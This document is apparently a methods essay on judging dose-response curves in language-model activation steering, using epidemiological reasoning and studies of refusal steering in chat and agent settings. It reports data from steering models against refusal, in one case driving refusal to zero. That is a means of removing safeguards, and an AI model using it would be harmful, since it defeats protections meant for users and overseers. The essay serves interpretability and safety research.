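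## What a full dose-response curve can and cannot establish

An experimenter produces a dose-response curve by fixing a set of doses in advance and reporting the result at each one. Most researchers would trust an effect more if it grew steadily with dose than if it appeared at only one dose. Epidemiologists have relied on the same intuition for decades, but have also found cases where it fails.

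### Gradients as evidence of a cause

Bradford Hill (1965), in *The environment and disease*, listed nine considerations for judging whether an exposure causes a disease. One was a gradient. For example, lung cancer deaths rise with the number of cigarettes people smoke each day, which in his view "adds a very great deal" to the simpler fact that smokers have a higher death rate than non-smokers.

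*Assessing causality in epidemiology* (Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues, 2020) argues that a dose-response gradient may be weaker evidence of causation than many people assume. A real cause can lack a gradient because it acts only above a threshold, as some allergens do. A gradient can also come from a confounder, something that affects both the exposure and the disease. In the paper's example, overcrowded housing leads people to drink more and also raises their risk of tuberculosis, so tuberculosis would rise with alcohol consumption even if alcohol had no effect on it.

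In a steering experiment, the researcher sets the dose, so no outside factor determines which trials get a higher one. But the vector's side effects also grow with dose, and they can produce a misleading gradient, just as an outside factor such as overcrowding can. Assigning doses at random doesn't prevent this, because higher doses bring stronger side effects however they are assigned.

Epidemiologists can check for confounding with a negative control, an outcome that the exposure cannot cause. For example, alcohol does not cause head lice, so if heavy drinkers still have more head lice after researchers adjust for overcrowding, the adjustment was probably inadequate. In steering, the comparison question is a negative control, because a vector that only helps the model detect injected thoughts should not change its answer about breathing underwater.

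A real effect can also rise and then fall. In the theory of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, the probability of "happy" peaks and then declines as steering strength increases, even though the model's output becomes steadily more joyful. Requiring a steady rise would therefore rule out a real effect.

### What a four-parameter fit needs

Fitting the four-parameter logistic means estimating the unsteered level E₀, the plateau E_max, the midpoint m and the steepness k. Four unknowns need at least four doses, and a fifth gives some indication of whether the formula suits the data. The position of the doses matters as much as their number. At doses far below the midpoint, the logistic formula reduces to

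E(x) − E₀ ≈ (E_max − E₀) · (x/m)^k

Here a lower plateau can cancel out a lower midpoint. The two curves below both have k = 2 and start at zero.

| Dose | Plateau 100%, midpoint 10 | Plateau 50%, midpoint 7.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 3.7% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 7.6% |
| 10 | 50% | 33% |
| 20 | 80% | 44% |

An experimenter would need about 29,000 trials per curve to tell the curves apart with 80% power at dose 3, but only about 30 per curve at dose 20.

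This is why Pinto's grid rule requires doses on both sides of the midpoint. A grid can meet this rule and still be too coarse. In older data on Llama-3.1-8B in chat, steering against refusal at five doses over an eightfold range gave a refusal rate of 72% at dose 4 and zero at 8, 12, 16 and 32. Almost all of the transition happened between doses 4 and 8, so the data locate the midpoint only to within a factor of two and do not show how steep the drop is.

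### One ratio for two curves

Pinto mainly asked whether a steering strength chosen in ordinary chat has the same effect when the model works as an agent. The agent prompt wraps the same task in a loop where the model reasons, calls tools and reads their output. The vectors made the model refuse either more or less often, and each model answered 200 items per dose in both settings.

Researchers often summarise such a comparison as a gain, the effect in the agent setting divided by the effect in chat at the same dose. In an earlier study, Pinto had treated the gain as a constant for each model. With full curves, it fell on both sides of 1 in all five cases that could be scored:

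| Model and direction of steering | Midpoint in chat | Midpoint as agent | Range of the gain across doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, more refusal | 4.8 | 5.9 | 0.07 to 1.11 |
| OLMo-2-7B, less refusal | 17.9 | 12.4 | 0.59 to 3.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, less refusal | 17.0 | 6.2 | 0.87 to 2.61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, more refusal | 33.0 | 20.6 | 0.84 to 10.05 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, more refusal | 17.8 | 17.5 | 0.91 to 2.01 |

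In any of these five cases, a researcher could report that the agent setting strengthens steering or that it weakens it, depending on the dose. In one of the five, the change in the gain with dose was not statistically clear.

Much of the variation comes from a difference in midpoints. Suppose that both settings have the same plateau and a steepness of 4, but the midpoint is 10 in chat and 5 in the agent. At dose 3, the effects are 0.8% and 11.5%, a gain of 14. At dose 20, they are 94% and almost 100%, a gain of 1.06. The gain approaches 1 at high doses wherever the midpoints are. It can cross 1 only if the curves also differ in some other way, such as steepness or starting level.

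Two models can therefore both have a gain near 1, which suggests that steering transfers almost unchanged, even when the doses they need have shifted in opposite directions. The gain was 1.00 in Llama at dose 9 and 1.04 in Qwen2.5-7B, steered towards refusal, at dose 53. But to reach its midpoint as an agent, Llama needed a dose about 21% higher, while Qwen needed one about 37% lower.

Measuring doses relative to the activation norm doesn't remove the disagreement. Activation norms were 9 to 14% smaller with the agent prompt than in chat, which makes a fixed dose relatively stronger. That would lower the agent's midpoint in every model, but Llama's went up.

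The size of the shift is less certain than its direction. Fitting other S-shaped formulas changed the size by up to a factor of three, and the four-parameter logistic fit best in only one of the five cases. In each case, the direction was the same in at least 93% of 56 alternative analyses. However, Llama is the only model whose midpoint clearly rose, and when Pinto used a stricter rule that left out the highest doses, the interval for Llama's shift included zero.

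The chat and agent prompts also differed in more than the setting, because only the chat prompt contained an instruction to comply. The curves did not help predict the result for the next model either. Pinto preregistered a prediction that the midpoint of Gemma-3-12B would be higher in the agent setting, but it was 38% lower. Outside replication is especially desirable because an automated AI research loop ran the experiments under the direction of a single independent researcher.

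### A midpoint in the wrong place

Pinto excluded a sixth pair of curves, which came from steering OLMo-2-7B towards refusal. The fitted midpoint was 16.7 in chat and 37.1 in the agent setting, a shift of +20.4. The shift was −3.6 when calculated instead from the doses at which the measured responses first crossed one half.

The agent's response follows an inverted U that collapses between doses 30 and 43, so the fitting program put a falling curve through the points. The curve's "midpoint" therefore marked the loss of the effect rather than its onset. Only 23% of the agent's outputs were coherent at dose 30, and only 1% at dose 43.

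The fit made this worse by giving more weight to doses with less uncertainty. At dose 43, only 2 of 200 agent outputs were coherent, too few to estimate the uncertainty. The program replaced the missing estimate with the smallest value allowed, so the least reliable point got the greatest weight. In chat, no output was coherent at that dose, and the program dropped the dose without warning.

Pinto excluded the case using a screen fixed beforehand. The screen rejects any midpoint above the dose at which the real vector stops separating the two settings better than random vectors do. Two of the eight pairs of curves failed the screen, and they were also the only two where the fitted midpoints and the simple crossings disagreed about the direction of the shift.

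Pinto does not treat −3.6 as the corrected answer, because the response at dose 30 is already based on fewer than a quarter of the outputs. But someone who saw only the fitted shift would have thought it was the largest upward shift in the study. A fitted midpoint is hard to interpret without the measured points and the number of coherent answers behind each one.

### The slope over a fixed range

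An older way to summarize a dose-response curve is to fit a straight line to it. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, steered two chat models on 40 sets of two-option questions. At each of seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5, they scored answers by the logit of the target option minus the logit of the other option. They called the slope of the best-fitting line the vector's "steerability". Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, later used the same measure.

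An average curve hides differences between questions. When the slope was calculated for each question separately, steering moved the model away from the target answer on almost half of the questions in several question sets. The slope also depended on whether the target option was labelled A or B, or was "Yes" or "No", although Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels when they built the vectors. A vector can therefore have a steady average dose-response partly because it favours a particular label. Braun found that steering was more reliable when the individual activation differences used to build a vector pointed in similar directions.

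A slope does not locate a threshold, a midpoint or a plateau, and it can miss a narrow window. Suppose an effect is 50% at strength 4 and zero at 0, 1, 2 and 8. The best-fitting line has a slope of 1.25 percentage points per unit of strength. An effect that rises steadily from zero to 10% at strength 8 has the same slope.

This doesn't undermine the original findings. Pinto notes that Tan and colleagues repeated their analysis with other ranges of multipliers and found much the same trends. Their aim was to measure how far a vector moves the answers within a modest range, and a straight line is a reasonable approximation for logits over such a range.

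### Do the downstream measures follow?

A rising curve on the question most closely related to the steering vector is only modest evidence that steering has produced the intended state. If it has, related measures should change too. Psychologists test this in people by asking them to write about, for example, a time they felt grateful, then measuring both their gratitude and its effects on other feelings.

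In *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?*, Fan (2026) tried replacing the writing task with steering. Each "twin" was a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that was given the survey profile of one of 100 real people and told to answer as that person. To make the steering vectors, Fan took activations from what participants in an earlier study had written about gratitude or about lacking control, and subtracted activations from what others had written on a contrasting topic. Fan scaled the vectors to length 1 and added them at layers 16 to 18.

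Each twin then rated statements from 1 to 7. The manipulation check directly measured gratitude or feeling in control. A closely related measure covered elevation (feeling moved or uplifted) or fatigue, and a less closely related one covered concern for people affected by tariffs or a desire for predictability. The table shows the average change relative to the same prompt without steering, and the last row shows the effect of the real writing task.

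| Strength | Gratitude | Elevation | Concern | Sense of control | Fatigue | Desire for predictability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | +0.12 | +0.22 | +0.27 | −1.16 | +0.95 | −0.01 |
| 2.5 | +0.70 | +0.97 | +0.18 | −1.30 | +1.09 | −0.05 |
| 3.2 | +1.85 | +2.03 | +0.53 | −1.42 | +1.42 | −0.11 |
| 3.9 | +2.24 | +2.35 | +0.41 | −2.05 | +1.94 | −0.46 |
| Writing task | +1.10 | +0.58 | +0.03 | −0.63 | +0.42 | +0.11 |

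Both manipulation checks and the closely related measures changed in step with dose, but the distantly related measures did not. Concern rose and fell from one strength to the next, and the desire for predictability changed clearly only at the highest strength, where it fell. In the original study, writing about a lack of control had slightly raised human participants' desire for predictability.

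Steering also raised gratitude and elevation in different proportions from the writing task. Writing raised elevation about half as much as gratitude, while steering raised it at least as much as gratitude at every strength. No single strength reproduced both effects of writing, because the steered twins matched the gratitude of twins that had done the writing task at a strength of about 2.7 but already exceeded them in elevation at 2.5.

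A general tendency to choose higher numbers could explain part of the gratitude result, because a higher number means more gratitude on every item in that half of the study. It cannot explain the result in the other half, where the sense of control fell while fatigue rose. Fan tested no random vectors, so it is unclear how much of the change a random vector of the same size would have caused. The gratitude vector may partly represent a topic, since a simple word-count classifier could perfectly separate the two kinds of writing.

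At the highest strength, 3.9, only 72% of the gratitude answers and 77% of the lack-of-control answers could be parsed into ratings, even after retries. The averages at that strength exclude the twins whose answers couldn't be parsed. If the missing twins had given the unsteered average for gratitude, the score would be 5.66 at strength 3.2 and 5.53 at 3.9, so the last step of the rise would disappear. The increase up to 3.2 is more reliable, because 97% of the answers at that strength were usable.

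The zero dose needs the same prompt as the other doses. Without steering, twins that skipped the writing task reported 0.43 points more fatigue than twins that had written about being in control. If Fan had used the twins that did the writing task as the baseline, steering at 1.8 would have appeared to raise fatigue by 1.37 points, but the change of prompt would have accounted for nearly a third of that increase.

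### Is a curve necessary?

An experimenter can show that a vector changes an answer without a full dose-response curve, by comparing one dose, chosen in advance, with no steering and with random vectors. Similarly, in GRADE, a widely used system for rating medical evidence, a dose-response gradient can raise the rating of non-randomised studies, while randomised trials start with a high rating. Shimonovich and colleagues attribute the upgrade to the belief that a gradient makes confounding less likely. An experimenter who sets the dose has already removed the ordinary kind of confounding.

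Testing a single dose also gives a more precise estimate for the same number of trials. With 2,100 trials, an experimenter can measure a true rate of 40% to within about 2 percentage points at one dose, or to within 5.5 points at each of seven doses if the trials are split evenly. Requiring a gradient would also wrongly count against the evidence for a mechanism with a sharp threshold.

All of this assumes that the experimenter knows which dose to test. Otherwise, a null result is nearly uninformative, as bamdad's first run with Qwen showed. A single dose is also not enough to compare two models or two prompts, because the result depends on where that dose falls on each curve. Nor can a single dose show that an effect is narrow, because that requires results from doses on either side.

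A result at one well-chosen dose can justify the claim that this vector, at this layer and dose, causes more reports of an injected thought, but not the claim that the model detects injections only within a certain range.

### Is a curve sufficient?

Even a perfectly measured curve does not identify the process behind it. Suppose the shift in the logit of "yes" at dose α is

L(α) − L(0) = s(α) + g(α)

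where s comes from detecting the injection and g from everything else the vector does. Whatever the measured curve looks like, setting s to zero and letting g equal the whole curve explains it exactly. More doses don't change this. Llama 3.1 8B's apparent detection of injections grew smoothly with dose, although it came from a general shift towards "yes".

To separate s from g, the experimenter has to add something that affects one of them differently from the other. A comparison question gives an estimate of g, though only if the side effects are about equally large on both questions. Fan's distant measures work in a similar way. The real writing task hardly changed concern for others, so the increase under steering is a sign that the vector did something that writing did not. (The steered twins started from a lower level of concern, which left them more room to rise.)

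Researchers could also disable the supposed mechanism and measure the whole curve again. In pharmacology, a blocker that higher doses of a drug can overcome shifts the drug's curve to the right, while one that they cannot overcome lowers the plateau. Researchers could run a similar test on Gemma by holding its gate features at their unsteered values across a range of doses. A shift to the right would suggest that a stronger injection can compensate for the fixed gates, perhaps through another route, while a lower plateau would suggest that some reports depend on the gates at any dose. Answers to the comparison question would have to stay roughly the same in both runs, since otherwise the intervention might just have made "yes" less likely overall.

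The shape of the curve can still be good evidence if researchers predict it in advance. Predicting only that detection will rise with dose is weak, because nearly every side effect rises too. A more specific prediction would be much harder to satisfy by accident, such as that detection will rise at half the dose once the refusal direction is removed, while responses to the comparison question stay flat.

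### A minimum report

A useful report of a steering window needs more than one curve, but it doesn't need to be very large. The example here covers one layer of one model, which is asked a yes/no question about an injected thought. It uses 300 sampled answers per condition, about the number needed to distinguish a 40% detection rate from a comparison rate of 29%.

The report should give each dose both as a raw length and as a fraction of the typical activation norm on the tokens that receive the vector. Relative units do not make models fully comparable. Dividing by the norm brought the chat midpoints in five of Pinto's cases to within a factor of 2.7 of each other, but adding Gemma-3-12B widened the range to a factor of almost 22.

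The narrower the window an experimenter wants to detect, the closer together the doses must be. For at least two doses to fall inside any window whose upper edge is w times its lower edge, each dose can be at most √w times the previous one. For a twofold window, each dose can be about 1.41 times the previous one, so seven doses cover an eightfold range. Adding a zero dose makes eight conditions. A small pilot can show roughly where to centre the doses, and the highest should be strong enough to make the model's text incoherent.

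| Measurement | Explanation it can exclude | Sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Target question at eight doses | A lucky result at one setting | 2,400 |
| Three comparison questions at eight doses | An equal shift on other questions | 7,200 |
| Twenty random vectors at seven doses, 15 answers each | An average push of that length having the same effect | 2,100 |
| Coherence of every answer | A rise or fall caused by dropping broken text | None, only more scoring |
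| Target and one comparison question on new prompts, at the chosen dose, its two neighbours and zero | A peak inflated by choosing the best dose | 2,400 |

The full report therefore requires 14,100 answers, about five times as many as a single-dose study with the same controls. The single-dose study would need 2,700: 600 for the target question with and without steering, 1,800 for the comparison questions and 300 for the random vectors. Even the full report would be far smaller than Pinto's main dataset, which has 137,600 runs.

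The comparison questions take most of the computation. Reading logits can reduce this because the model processes each prompt once instead of writing a full answer, which leaves 5,700 answers to sample. For a fair comparison, the target question must also be measured from logits. Sampled answers are still necessary to assess coherence and check whether the model names the right concept.

The random vectors are the weakest part of this budget because fifteen answers per vector are enough to estimate their average effect, but not to show that the real vector beats each one. That would take 300 answers per random vector, or 6,000 per dose, and beating all twenty would still only give a p-value of 1/21, about 0.048. An experimenter could run this test only at the dose chosen for confirmation.

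At every dose, the report should include the number of coherent answers, the effect among them and the effect among all answers. Data for individual prompts and concepts should be available too.

Narrower windows require many more doses. To guarantee two doses inside a window of 1.33, the upper limit for Llama 8B steered towards security, each dose would have to be about 1.15 times the last, which means 16 doses to cover an eightfold range. Finding the right region with a coarse sweep and then covering a twofold range around it takes fewer doses, since the finer grid needs only six at that spacing. The finer grid should use new prompts.
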